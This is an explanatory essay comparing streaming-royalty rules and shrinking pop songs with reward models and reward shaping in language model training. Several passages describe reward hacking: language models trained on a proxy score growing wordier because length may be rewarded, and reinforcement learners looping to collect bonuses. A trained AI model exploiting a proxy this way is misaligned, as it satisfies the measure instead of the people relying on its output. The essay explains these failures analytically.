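# Payment rules in music streaming and the shape of songs, as evidence about rewards in language model training

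## How streaming services pay for songs and how language models are rewarded

Music streaming services give listeners access to a large catalogue of recordings in return for a monthly fee or for hearing advertisements. In the United States, they brought in 84% of the $17.7 billion that recorded music earned in 2024, according to figures from the industry's trade body cited in Schnidman's *Playing to the Algorithm* (2026). Spotify, the largest service, reports 761 million users, including 293 million paying subscribers. A song on these services earns money once a listener has played it for about 30 seconds, and it earns nothing extra if the listener stays to the end. Many critics say this rule has made pop songs shorter and quicker to start.

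People who train language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to set such rules. They can't directly measure whether an answer is good, so they reward models for scoring well on a substitute measure, and the trained models are often wordier than anyone wanted. Whether the musical case helps explain this depends on how each reward works.

### From the subscriber to the artist

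The streaming service and the rightsholder stand between the listener and the musician. The service collects the money and pays the rightsholder, who controls the recording or the underlying composition and licenses it to the service. For recordings, the rightsholder is usually a record label or a distributor (a company that delivers an independent artist's tracks to the services), and for compositions it is usually a publisher or collecting society. By Schnidman's figures, Sony, Universal and Warner together hold 77% of the market for recordings.

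Spotify first subtracts money it collects but does not keep, such as taxes and card-processing fees. It then pays roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to rightsholders, according to its guide for artists. About four-fifths of that goes to recordings and the rest to compositions. Without deductions, a $10 subscription would yield about $5.33 for recordings and $1.33 for compositions.

How much an artist receives depends on a private contract with a label or distributor, and Spotify does not know the terms. Under a traditional deal, the label keeps the larger part in exchange for promotion and other support, and it has often paid an advance that the royalties must first repay. Artists who release music themselves may pay only a small fee to an upload service and keep "the vast majority", according to a Spotify executive quoted in ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*. The payment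 rule therefore applies directly to rightsholders and affects performers only through what the label or distributor passes on.

### Royalty-bearing streams and streamshare

The unit of payment is the royalty-bearing stream, a play long enough to earn money. Schnidman gives the threshold as 30 seconds, which is also when a play is added to the counts artists see, according to Spotify's *How your streams are counted*. A listener who gives up on a song after 31 seconds and one who plays a nine-minute track to the end each produce one royalty-bearing stream. However, Spotify now requires a longer play for certain kinds of track, and since April 2024 it has paid for a recording only if the track drew at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months.

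Spotify, like the other major services, does not pay a set price for each of these streams. It pays by streamshare, a song's royalty-bearing streams divided by all such streams on the service in the period:

$$s_j=\frac{RBS_j}{\sum_k RBS_k}$$

Here $RBS_j$ is the number of royalty-bearing streams of song $j$ in a month, and the sum in the denominator is over all songs. Spotify does this calculation separately for each country, so if an artist has 1% of the streams in a country, the rightsholder receives 1% of the recording royalties that Spotify pays there. The average payout per stream, which is total payouts divided by total streams, falls when subscribers listen more because the same fees are spread over more streams.

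Pro rata payment divides one common pool of money among artists by streamshare. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) assumes that each subscriber pays $10 a month and that $7 of it goes to artists. If one subscriber plays artist A 90 times and the only other subscriber plays artist B 10 times, the pool holds $14. A has 90% of the streams and receives $12.60, while B receives $1.40, although each artist has one paying fan. User-centric payment would give each artist $7, because it divides each subscriber's contribution only among the artists that subscriber played. Under pro rata payment, the people who play the most tracks direct the most money, regardless of how much they pay.

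### The contract of 2011

The contract between Spotify and Sony from 2011, when Spotify entered the American market, shows how streamshare turns into a sum of money. Schnidman reports its main terms: a revenue share of 60%, a fee of $6 per subscriber, and a fee of $0.0225 per stream for listeners on the free tier, which carries advertisements. In each case Spotify owed the larger of two amounts. With everything in dollars, song $j$ earned from subscribers

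$$s_j\times\max\left(0.60\times\text{subscription revenue},\;\; 6\times\text{number of subscribers}\right)$$

and from ad-supported listeners

$$\max\left(0.60\times s_j\times\text{advertising revenue},\;\; 0.0225\times RBS_j\right).$$

A 60% share of the subscription price at the time, $9.99, was $5.99, so the two subscriber amounts were practically equal. Both set a total first and then divided it, so extra streams for one song reduced the other songs' shares. The ad-supported fee was different because services paid it for every stream. It applied whenever advertising brought in less than 3.75 cents a stream, since 60% of 3.75 cents is 2.25 cents.

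Spotify has renegotiated these rates, and the current terms are not public. The contract's most-favoured-nation clause guaranteed Sony terms as good as any competitor's, so Schnidman concludes that all three big labels probably had the same rates in 2011. Cheaper family and student plans have since lowered the average revenue per subscriber, so a $6 fee, if unchanged, would now be worth more than a 60% share. But Singer and Rosenblatt, in a 2023 book that Schnidman cites, treat the fee as only a minimum and put the share at about 65%, close to the two-thirds that Spotify states.

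### What a recommender system adds

No song earns anything until somebody plays it, and Spotify holds more than 100 million tracks. A recommender system is the software that chooses which songs to offer a listener. Its suggestions appear in the home feed, in playlists and in search results, as Spotify explains in its account of recommendations, and they decide to a considerable extent which songs get the chance to earn. Schnidman writes the probability that a given listener plays a given song as

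$$P(\text{play})=P(\text{offer})\,P(\text{play}\mid\text{offer})+\big(1-P(\text{offer})\big)\,P(\text{play}\mid\text{no offer})$$

where an "offer" means that the recommender put the song forward. The part after the plus sign covers listeners who come to the song some other way, for instance by searching for it.

In Schnidman's sample of about two million plays from the summer of 2018, the recommender supplied 14% of plays through algorithmic playlists and radio. Another 21% came from charts and playlists that human editors compile, and 64% from listeners' own collections and searches. About 57% of plays lasted long enough to earn a royalty, but only 33% ran to the end. The sample leaves out sessions of fewer than ten songs. The data also sort listening times into only four broad bins, and Schnidman gets the 57% by assuming that every play outside the shortest bin reached 30 seconds. The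 service has changed a good deal since 2018.

Still, the difference between 57% and 33% matters, because payment and recommendation may depend on different things. A play earns money at 30 seconds. According to Singer and Rosenblatt, the recommender favours songs that listeners finish and marks down songs that they abandon. Schnidman builds the same idea into a statistical model of the recommender, though Spotify does not disclose the real system. A rightsholder who wants income therefore has reason to satisfy both the payment rule and the recommender, and a change in songs could be a response to either.

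Spotify also changes its recommendations for commercial and policy reasons. Through its *Discovery Mode*, an artist or label can nominate a song and pay Spotify 30% of the recording royalties from its streams in the parts of the service where the mode is active. This improves the song's chance of being recommended but doesn't guarantee it, according to *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*, a help page from the distributor LANDR. In August 2026 Spotify announced that it would by default exclude "AI Personas", artist profiles with a photorealistic AI-generated identity, from its recommendations. By October it had also removed more than 50 million spam and AI-generated tracks from recommendations over the course of a year, as McNeal reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (2026). A track that is removed from recommendations but stays on the service is subject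 to the same payment formula as before, but listeners have one less way to find it.

### How a language model gets its reward

A language model produces text in response to a prompt. Its developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further to give answers that people find good. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule for acting. Researchers therefore call the model the policy during this further training. It assigns a probability, $\pi(y\mid x)$, to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

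For some tasks a program can check the answer. For an explanation or a piece of advice there is usually no such check, so developers collect preference judgements: a person, or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. From these judgements they train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The usual link between scores and judgements is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

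$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

The probability that a judge prefers one response depends only on how much higher its score $r$ is than the other's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

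Because only differences between scores count, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities. This ambiguity is harmless, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses a worse one. Many different reward functions fit the same judgements, and collecting more judgements does not by itself identify the right one. If judges preferred thorough answers, and the thorough answers in the collection were also the long ones, a reward model that scores length may explain the choices as well as one that scores thoroughness.

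With the reward model in place, training turns to the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left at that, the policy could end up producing strange text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from the model it started as. Lamparth and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

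$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and the policy's responses to them, $\tilde R$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model would rarely give. The product $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

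The policy that does best on this objective has a compact form:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\tilde R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and a smaller $\beta$ makes that growth steeper. The sign $\propto$ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to one. The sizes of the scores therefore matter as well as their order, so two reward models can rank every pair of responses alike and still produce different policies.

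### Proxies and reward shaping

A proxy is something measurable that people reward in place of what they really want. The 30-second play is a proxy for a listener's interest in a song, and the reward model's score is a proxy for the quality of an answer. Lamparth and colleagues write $R$ for the true reward and $\tilde R$ for the learned proxy. A proxy works well enough as long as the easiest ways to raise it also raise the thing it stands for. The worry in both fields is that there is an easier way to raise the proxy without raising what it stands for.

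Reward shaping means adding to or altering a reward in order to steer learning, whether or not this changes which behaviour is best. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in one of their experiments, where they subtract a charge for length:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{tok}}}{100}$$

$R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's original score, and $n_{\mathrm{tok}}$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. With $\lambda=4$, every extra hundred tokens lowers the score by four points. This penalty is meant to be able to change which answer scores best, whereas a theorem that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 describes additions to a reward that never do. Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams a year is similar to the penalty because it keeps the 30-second unit but changes what some of those units are worth.

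The two cases differ in ways that affect what a change in songs can show about a change in a model's outputs. Labels and musicians have their own tastes and careers, and recommender systems spread in the same years as the payment rule, so songs may have changed for other reasons. A policy in training responds only to the score and the KL penalty. A developer can also train it with and without a length penalty and compare the results, but nobody can rerun the history of pop music under a different payment rule.

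## Working out what a rule rewards before looking at the results

A payment rule is a formula, so anyone can calculate what it rewards before any songs change. The method is to write down what a producer earns, change one feature of the product while keeping its quality the same, and see whether earnings rise. For songs, "the same quality" can mean that listeners enjoy each minute as much as before. If earnings rise, producers have a financial reason to make the change even though it doesn't improve the song. Finding out whether musicians actually made such changes requires measuring real songs.

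### Halving the songs

Suppose a service has a hundred artists, all with four-minute songs, and nobody skips. Listeners give each artist an hour a month, which makes 15 streams per artist and 1,500 in total. Under pro rata payment each artist receives 1% of the pool. One artist then switches to two-minute songs, and listeners still give that artist an hour. The hour now holds 30 streams, the total rises to 1,515, and the artist's share becomes

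$$\frac{30}{1515}=1.98\%$$

The other 99 artists' shares drop to 15/1515, or 0.99% each. Subscribers pay the same fees as before, so the extra money comes entirely from those 99.

The other artists can win back their lost share by halving the length of their songs too. If all hundred do so, each gets 30 of 3,000 streams, which is 1% again, and each stream pays half what it did before. An artist who kept making four-minute songs would get 15 of 2,985 streams, or about 0.5%. So an artist earns more by shortening songs whatever the others do, but once everybody has done it, nobody earns more than at the start.

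In general, if listeners spend time $H_i$ on artist $i$, whose songs have length $L_i$, the artist's share is

$$s_i=\frac{H_i/L_i}{\sum_k H_k/L_k}$$

An artist with share $s$ of all streams who doubles their streams ends up with a share of $2s/(1+s)$. That nearly doubles a 1% share but raises a 25% share only to 40%, because many of the streams that lose value are the artist's own. A big record label would therefore gain proportionally less from shortening all its songs than an independent musician would, and a company that owned every recording would gain nothing.

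A similar asymmetry appears when artists buy fake streams. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, models this as a game and finds that the artists who cheat are those with small shares of real streams. The cheating is limited because each fake stream costs money and makes every stream worth less, so eventually another would cost more than it earns. This limit hardly applies to shortening songs, since cutting two minutes from a song costs almost nothing.

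### When listening time does not stay fixed

All of this assumes that the artist keeps the full hour. That is reasonable for a commuter who plays music for the length of a bus ride, but not for listeners who play a set number of songs. Someone who plays a favourite song once every morning will play it once whether it lasts two minutes or four, and a playlist of 15 tracks yields 15 streams however short they are. If everybody listened like that, the artist with two-minute songs would still have 15 streams and 1% of the pool.

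Real listeners are presumably somewhere in between. If they filled half of the freed thirty minutes with more of the same artist, the artist would have 22.5 streams and a 1.49% share. Halving the length of the songs increases the artist's payment as long as the artist keeps more than half of the original listening time.

The time horizon also matters. Yu's model covers a short subscription term, such as a month, and holds each user's streams and favourite artists constant during that term. But over several years, subscribers who dislike what they hear can move to other artists or cancel.

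Taken to its limit, the fixed-time assumption implies that songs should last about 31 seconds, which is absurd. An hour holds 116 plays of a 31-second song, which would be worth 7.3% of the pool in the example. Pop songs still last minutes, so something outside the formula must be keeping them longer, perhaps listeners' patience or musicians' own idea of what a song is. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the pressure much more reliably than how short songs will become.

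### The first thirty seconds

A song's opening needs a different calculation. Suppose 100 people start a song and 20 leave before the 30-second mark, so 80 streams earn money. If a longer introduction makes 30 people leave early instead, only 70 streams earn money, a fall of 12.5%. One interviewee told The Washington Times (2025) that producers and songwriters plan around the threshold by "putting the hooks at front" (a hook is the catchiest part of a song).

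This example holds the number of starts fixed. If early skips also led the recommender to offer the song less often, the loss would be larger than 12.5%.

### The same change under four payment rules

Pro rata and user-centric payment both count streams. Per-second payment instead divides the pool by listening time, an option Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero mention as part of the industry's debate about how to measure streams. Another alternative, equal split, divides each subscriber's fee evenly among the artists they played, no matter how often they played each one.

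Equal split can be derived from the Shapley value, a concept in cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The Shapley value pays each member of a group the average of what that member adds, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2024), in *The Shapley index for music streaming platforms*, define the worth of a group of artists as the fees of the subscribers who play nobody outside it. With that definition, each artist's Shapley value equals their payment under equal split.

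*New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) gives a small example that makes the rules easy to compare. Three subscribers each pay one unit of money. The first plays artist 1 a hundred times, the second plays artist 2 ten times, and the third plays artist 1 ten times and artist 2 twenty times. If artist 2 halves the length of its songs and its fans listen for as long as before, its streams double. Assuming all songs were the same length to begin with, artist 2's pay changes as follows.

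| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | 0.64 | 1.06 | +65% |
| User-centric | 1.67 | 1.80 | +8% |
| Per-second | 0.64 | 0.64 | none |
| Equal split | 1.50 | 1.50 | none |

User-centric payment weakens the reward for short songs without removing it. The second subscriber's whole fee already goes to artist 2, so extra streams from that subscriber earn artist 2 nothing more. Artist 2 can gain only from the third subscriber's fee, where its share rises from two-thirds to four-fifths. The reward therefore depends on how loyal fans are. If every subscriber in the earlier example spread their listening evenly over all hundred artists, an artist who halved the length of their songs would get 1.98% of the money under user-centric payment too.

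Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero have a formal test for this, which they call non-unilateral manipulability. A rule passes if an artist can never earn more by getting more streams from existing fans while other artists' streams stay the same. They introduce the test because of the complaint about short songs. A fan with twelve minutes to spare can produce four streams of three-minute songs or three of four-minute songs. Equal split passes, but pro rata and user-centric payment fail. They acknowledge that their model contains only numbers of streams, so song length enters it indirectly.

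They also show that among rules that divide each subscriber's fee solely among the artists that subscriber played, only equal split passes. But equal split ignores how much people listen. If three subscribers all play one artist 200 times and another 100 times, the two artists earn the same. It also allows a new way to cheat. In the example above, artist 2 could move half of its songs to a second artist name. The third subscriber would then be playing three "artists", two of them the same musician, and artist 2's total would rise from 1.50 to 1.67. In *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) test rules for Sybil-proofness, meaning that nobody gains by splitting into several identities. Equal split fails that test, while pro rata and user-centric payment pass it.

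Per-second payment rewards longer songs if listeners play a set number of songs rather than listen for a set time. If one of the hundred artists with 15 plays each doubles its songs to eight minutes and people still play them 15 times, that artist accounts for 120 of the 6,060 minutes played, or 1.98%. Halving song length under pay per stream produced the same gain. Which rule is neutral about length therefore depends on how people listen, and a service would have to find that out before choosing a rule for its neutrality.

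Per-second payment would also do little for slow introductions. Suppose early skippers leave after 15 seconds and everyone else hears all 240. With 20 early skips per hundred starts, the song collects 19,500 seconds of listening. With 30, it collects 17,250, a fall of 11.5%, compared with 12.5% under the 30-second rule. The two rules differ more after the 30-second threshold, where every departure would now reduce the artist's pay. Under equal split, a slow introduction matters only if it keeps a subscriber from reaching 30 seconds on even one of the artist's songs that month.

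A streaming service has to consider more than song length when it chooses a payment rule. Under pro rata payment, light listeners subsidise heavy listeners' favourite artists, but *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the service and the artists can both still prefer pro rata.

### Bonuses that leave the best choice unchanged

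Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into the same problem when they added bonuses to help a system learn faster. A lecture at Brown University (2024) describes a robot footballer that earns reward for scoring goals and a little extra for getting the ball. It earns the extra with every touch, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. Pay per stream is similar because the artist is paid again each time another song plays past 30 seconds.

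In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a system to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 identifies bonuses that can't go wrong in this way. The learner moves through a series of states $z_0, z_1, z_2,\dots$ and tries to maximise its total reward, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(z)$, called its potential, which works like height on a map. The bonus for moving from $z$ to $z'$ is the difference

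$$F(z,z')=\gamma\,\Phi(z')-\Phi(z)$$

Climbing earns a bonus, and going back down costs as much as the climb earned, apart from discounting. To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses along any route:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(z_1)-\Phi(z_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(z_2)-\Phi(z_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(z_3)-\Phi(z_2)\big]+\dots=-\Phi(z_0)$$

When the discounted bonuses are added up, every potential after the first cancels, and discounting shrinks the term left at the end to zero. The sum depends only on where the learner started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays best. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reaches the same result one action at a time. The value of each action in a state $z$ falls by $\Phi(z)$, which is the same for all actions, so their order can't change. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$),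 the theorem needs a task that is certain to finish in a fixed final state. The bonuses then add up to the final potential minus the starting one.

Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal adds 100. If each move towards the goal also adds a bonus of 3, a forward move gains 2 points and a backward move loses 1, so riding forward and back gains 1 point each time. A bicycle that does this for ever scores more than one that reaches the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in potential between positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still gains 2 points but a backward move loses 4. Riding forward and back then loses 2 points, as it would with no bonus.

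Such a bonus gives the learner early hints about which states are promising. Pay per stream does not have this form. Let the state be the number of minutes that a listener has heard from an artist, and follow one listener from 0 to 60. A payment based on potentials would total $\Phi(60)-\Phi(0)$ however the hour was divided into songs. Pay per stream totals 15 units for four-minute songs and 30 for two-minute songs, and no choice of $\Phi$ can produce both. Per-second payment does fit, with $\Phi$ equal to the seconds heard, so it is neutral about song length as long as the hour is fixed. When song length affects how long people listen, it also changes the final state, and the guarantee no longer holds.

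The theorem does not imply that a streaming service should pay by potentials. It covers additions to a reward that already expresses the designer's aim, and a service has no complete reward for good music to which its royalties are added. The service pays royalties to influence what people produce, and a payment that could never change anyone's best choice would be no use for that.

The theorem is more helpful as a check. If a bonus doesn't cancel out, its designer should look for a loop that collects it repeatedly. According to the Brown University lecture, the converse also holds: for any bonus outside this form, there is some task in which a learner could exploit it. The designer's own task may not be one of those, so the designer still has to do the calculation for it.

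### Effort that moves to the measured task

So far we have assumed that quality stays fixed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when it can fall. They consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder at them, but draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that appear in the tests and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

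Their model gives the best rate of pay, $\alpha$, for a measured task 1 when nobody can measure task 2:

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ describes how much harder each task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The denominator accounts for the worker's dislike of risk, $r$, and the noise in the measurement, $\sigma^2$. Suppose there is no noise and every other quantity except $C_{12}$ equals 1. The best rate is then $1-C_{12}$, which is 1 if the tasks don't affect each other and one half if $C_{12}$ is 0.5. If $C_{12}$ is 0.5 and the unmeasured task is three times as valuable as the measured one, the best rate is −0.5, so the employer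 should charge the worker for doing more of the measured task, even though that task is useful.

Sometimes it is best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail. They assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, that the contractor has no preference between the two kinds of effort, and that people will willingly do some work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their effort into being punctual, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide their effort as the homeowner asks.

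For a song, the measured task is to keep people listening for 30 seconds, and the unmeasured one is to make the rest worth hearing. The payment rule's effect on the rest depends on the sign of $C_{12}$. If work on the hook takes time away from the bridge and the ending, $C_{12}$ is positive and the rule damages them. If the same good idea improves the whole song, $C_{12}$ is negative and paying for the opening encourages work on the rest. The rule also rewards the unmeasured task indirectly, since people replay songs they like and each replay can earn another royalty.

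A streaming service can hardly pay a fixed wage, because almost anyone can upload to it. Ghosh and colleagues require any sensible rule to give nothing to artists with no listeners, which excludes paying everybody equally. But another part of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that strong incentives may do less harm in music than in the contractor's case. They argue that high commissions suit independent contractors better than employees, because contractors own assets whose future value they want to protect. A musician's reputation and a label's back catalogue are assets of this kind, and a run of songs that are good for only 30 seconds would reduce the value of both. A language model in training has no such asset unless its developers build an equivalent into the reward.

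## Measuring whether songs changed: length and openings

American hit songs are almost a minute shorter than they were in 1990. The Washington Post found that the average length of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, the main weekly chart in the United States, fell from over four minutes to around three, according to MusicRadar's *A song doesn't need to be longer than 2 minutes 30*. Data scientists at UCLA found a similar fall in a broader set of 160,000 songs on Spotify, from an average of 4:19 for songs released in 1990 to 3:17 for those released in 2020, according to Statista.

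However, a series that starts in 1990 begins near a peak in song length. The Press and Journal reported that British number ones averaged three minutes by 1967 and four by 1984. They began to shorten in the late 1990s and were close to three minutes again by the early 2020s. According to *Why Songs Seem Shorter* (Chien, 2025), a typical song earlier in the twentieth century ran about two and a half minutes. So a three-minute hit is short only by the standards of the 1980s and 1990s, and the British decline began about a decade before Spotify existed.

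The decline in the length of American hits sped up in the 2010s. Schnidman plots the average length of Hot 100 songs by year of release from 1990 to 2022, and the line gets noticeably steeper in that decade. Quartz reported a drop from 3:50 to 3:30 between 2013 and 2018, or about four seconds a year. The Washington Post's figure of almost a minute over three decades works out to less than two seconds a year.

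Over the same five years, the share of hits lasting 2:30 or less rose from 1% to 6%. These very short songs explain only a small part of the 20-second drop in average length. Replacing 5% of the chart with songs a minute and a half shorter would lower the average by 4.5 seconds, so most of the drop must have come from hits of more ordinary length.

### After 2019

Measurements of song length since 2019 disagree on whether songs got shorter or longer. Chien, writing for the analytics company Chartmetric, puts the average song on Spotify's charts at around three minutes in 2024, 30 seconds shorter than in 2019, with nearly half of the fall coming in the final year. BBC News found that the average in the UK Top 40 rose from a low of around 3:15 in 2019 to just under 3:30 in 2025. Those numbers come from MusicRadar's *I don't know if we're going to get back to Bohemian Rhapsody-length*, which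 read them off the BBC's graphs because the BBC gave no exact figures. BBC World Service's *How TikTok and streaming changed pop music* gives a low of 3:12.

A third comparison shows almost no change. MIDiA Research's *How the DNA of a hit changed in the last five years* (2025) compared the top ten songs on the Hot 100 in one week of July 2020 with the top ten in one week of early 2025. The average length fell from 221.5 seconds to 219.2, according to om.co's *2020-to-2025* (2025).

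The newest American data come from Hit Songs Deconstructed, a company that analyses hits for songwriters. According to its *2025 Staying Power Highlights from the Report* (2026), 22 of the songs that reached the US top ten in 2025 stayed there for ten weeks or more. Those songs averaged 3:17, and the rest averaged 3:29. The company's *Year-End 2025 Select Report Highlights* counts 64 top-ten songs that year, which makes the overall average about 3:25. An earlier article (Hit Songs Deconstructed, 2021) put the average at 3:36 in 2018 and 3:10 in 2019, with little change from then until 2021. By this measure, American hits have lengthened since 2019 by about as much as British ones.

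| Series | Songs in the average | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien | Songs on Spotify's charts | about 3:30 (2019) | about 3:00 (2024) |
| MIDiA Research | US top ten, one week in each year | 3:42 (2020) | 3:39 (2025) |
| Hit Songs Deconstructed | US top ten, whole year | 3:10 (2019) | about 3:25 (2025) |
| BBC News | UK Top 40 | about 3:15 (2019) | just under 3:30 (2025) |

Part of the American rise may come from a difference in which songs were counted. The two reports on 2025 leave out holiday songs, and the earlier article may have included them. Several Christmas songs that return to the chart every December last little more than two minutes, so including them would lower the 2019 average.

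### Why the series disagree

The measured change in song length depends heavily on the starting year. Songs in the US top ten were about 15 seconds longer in 2025 than in 2019, but about 11 seconds shorter than in 2018. The British series has the same weakness, because its 2025 average is the highest since 2018. An increase measured from the lowest year on record may only be a return to normal.

MIDiA's result is the easiest to set aside, because ten songs are too few. In Schnidman's sample of about 130,000 songs that people played on Spotify in 2018, the standard deviation of song length was 68 seconds. If hits varied that much, an average of ten would have a standard error of

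$$\frac{68}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 21.5\text{ seconds}$$

and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 30 seconds. Hits probably vary less than that, but with even half the spread a change of 2.3 seconds would tell us nothing. The ten songs of 2025 also included three by Kendrick Lamar, so one rapper's habits counted for almost a third of the average.

Even fewer songs reach number one. Only seven did so on the Hot 100 in 2025, so a single song could move the share of short number ones by 14 percentage points. It takes decades of data to establish a meaningful trend in number ones. According to the 2021 article from Hit Songs Deconstructed, the share of number ones under three minutes more than quintupled between 2018 and 2019 to nearly half, fell to a quarter in 2020, and reached nearly two-thirds by August 2021.

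Differences in country and chart type probably explain some of the gap between Chartmetric and the BBC. A Spotify chart ranks songs by streams alone, while the UK Top 40 also counts sales, and the Hot 100 counts sales and radio play. The mix of music differs too. Latin music, one of the five genres Chien tracks, is much less prominent in the British chart than among Spotify's listeners worldwide, and its songs became 29 seconds shorter between 2018 and 2024.

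Researchers also have to decide whether to count each song once or once for every week it spends on the chart. Most songs leave quickly: *Charting the life of Billboard hits through memory, turnover, and predictability* (2026) finds that about 53% spend fewer than eight weeks on the Hot 100. Counting songs gives each of these the same weight as a hit that lasts a year, and counting weeks gives the long-lasting hits most of the weight. For the 2025 top ten, the average is 3:25 if each song counts once. If the 22 long-lasting songs held four-fifths of the weekly places, the average over places would be

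$$0.8\times 197+0.2\times 209\approx 199\text{ seconds}$$

or 3:19. The six-second difference comes entirely from the method of counting.

This matters more because the time songs stay on the chart has changed. *Is it getting harder to make a hit?* (2024) finds that the average stay grew to about 20 weeks by the mid-2000s, twice what it was in 1959, and has since dropped. Billboard also affects the average by removing songs that have spent 20 weeks on the Hot 100 and fallen below number 50. At the very top of the chart, stays have lengthened again. The songs in MIDiA's 2020 week had spent an average of 18.6 weeks on the Hot 100, and those in its 2025 week had spent 33.3. An average over weeks can therefore change because old hits stay longer, even if new songs are no different.

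A series can assign a song to the year it was released, as Schnidman does, or to the year it charted, as the BBC does. One of the BBC's examples of the return of longer songs is Chappell Roan's "Pink Pony Club", which lasts 4:18. Roan released it in 2020, when short songs dominated the charts, and it became a hit several years later. It is evidence that songs were getting longer in 2025 only if it is assigned to its chart year. The release year is better for studying how musicians responded to a rule, since it is closer to when they wrote the song. However, the latest years in a release-year series are incomplete, because some of their songs have yet to chart.

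### Which songs chart and how musicians write them

The average length of songs on a chart can fall even if nobody writes shorter songs. Suppose 40% of the songs are hip-hop, averaging 3:00, and the other 60% are pop, averaging 3:40. The average across the chart is 3:24. If the proportions switch, it falls to 3:16, although hip-hop and pop songs are as long as before.

The change in an average can be split into these two parts. If genre $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the chart and its songs have average length $L_g$, then

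$$\Delta \bar L=\sum_g \bar w_g\,\Delta L_g+\sum_g \bar L_g\,\Delta w_g$$

where $\bar w_g$ and $\bar L_g$ are the averages of the starting and final values. The first sum is the change within genres, and the second is the effect of some genres gaining ground on others. In the example the first sum is zero and the second is −8 seconds.

Chien's genre figures allow a rough version of this calculation for Spotify. Between 2018 and 2024, average song length fell by 17 to 29 seconds in pop, hip-hop, alternative, dance and Latin music, with the largest falls in hip-hop and Latin. The first sum is a weighted average of these falls, so for the five genres together it must also be between 17 and 29 seconds, whatever their shares. A shift towards hip-hop, whose songs tend to be short, therefore can't explain the whole decline. It may not explain much of it, since pop led in both 2018 and 2024 and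 hip-hop only in the years between.

Genre is a coarse category, though, and the songs that chart within a genre can change too. The clearest case is the American top ten in 2019. That June, *Billboard Hot 100 Top 10s in 2019 Are, On Average, 30 Seconds* (Trust, 2019) reported that top-ten songs were half a minute shorter than the year before. A few very short songs had become enormous hits, above all Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road", which at 1:53 was the shortest number one since 1965. This is a more likely explanation than songwriters in general cutting half a minute from their work within a year. If the other nine songs in a week averaged 3:30, "Old Town Road" would bring the top ten's average down to 3:20. The remix with Billy Ray Cyrus, which lasts 2:37, would bring it down only to 3:25, so the choice of recording also affects the result.

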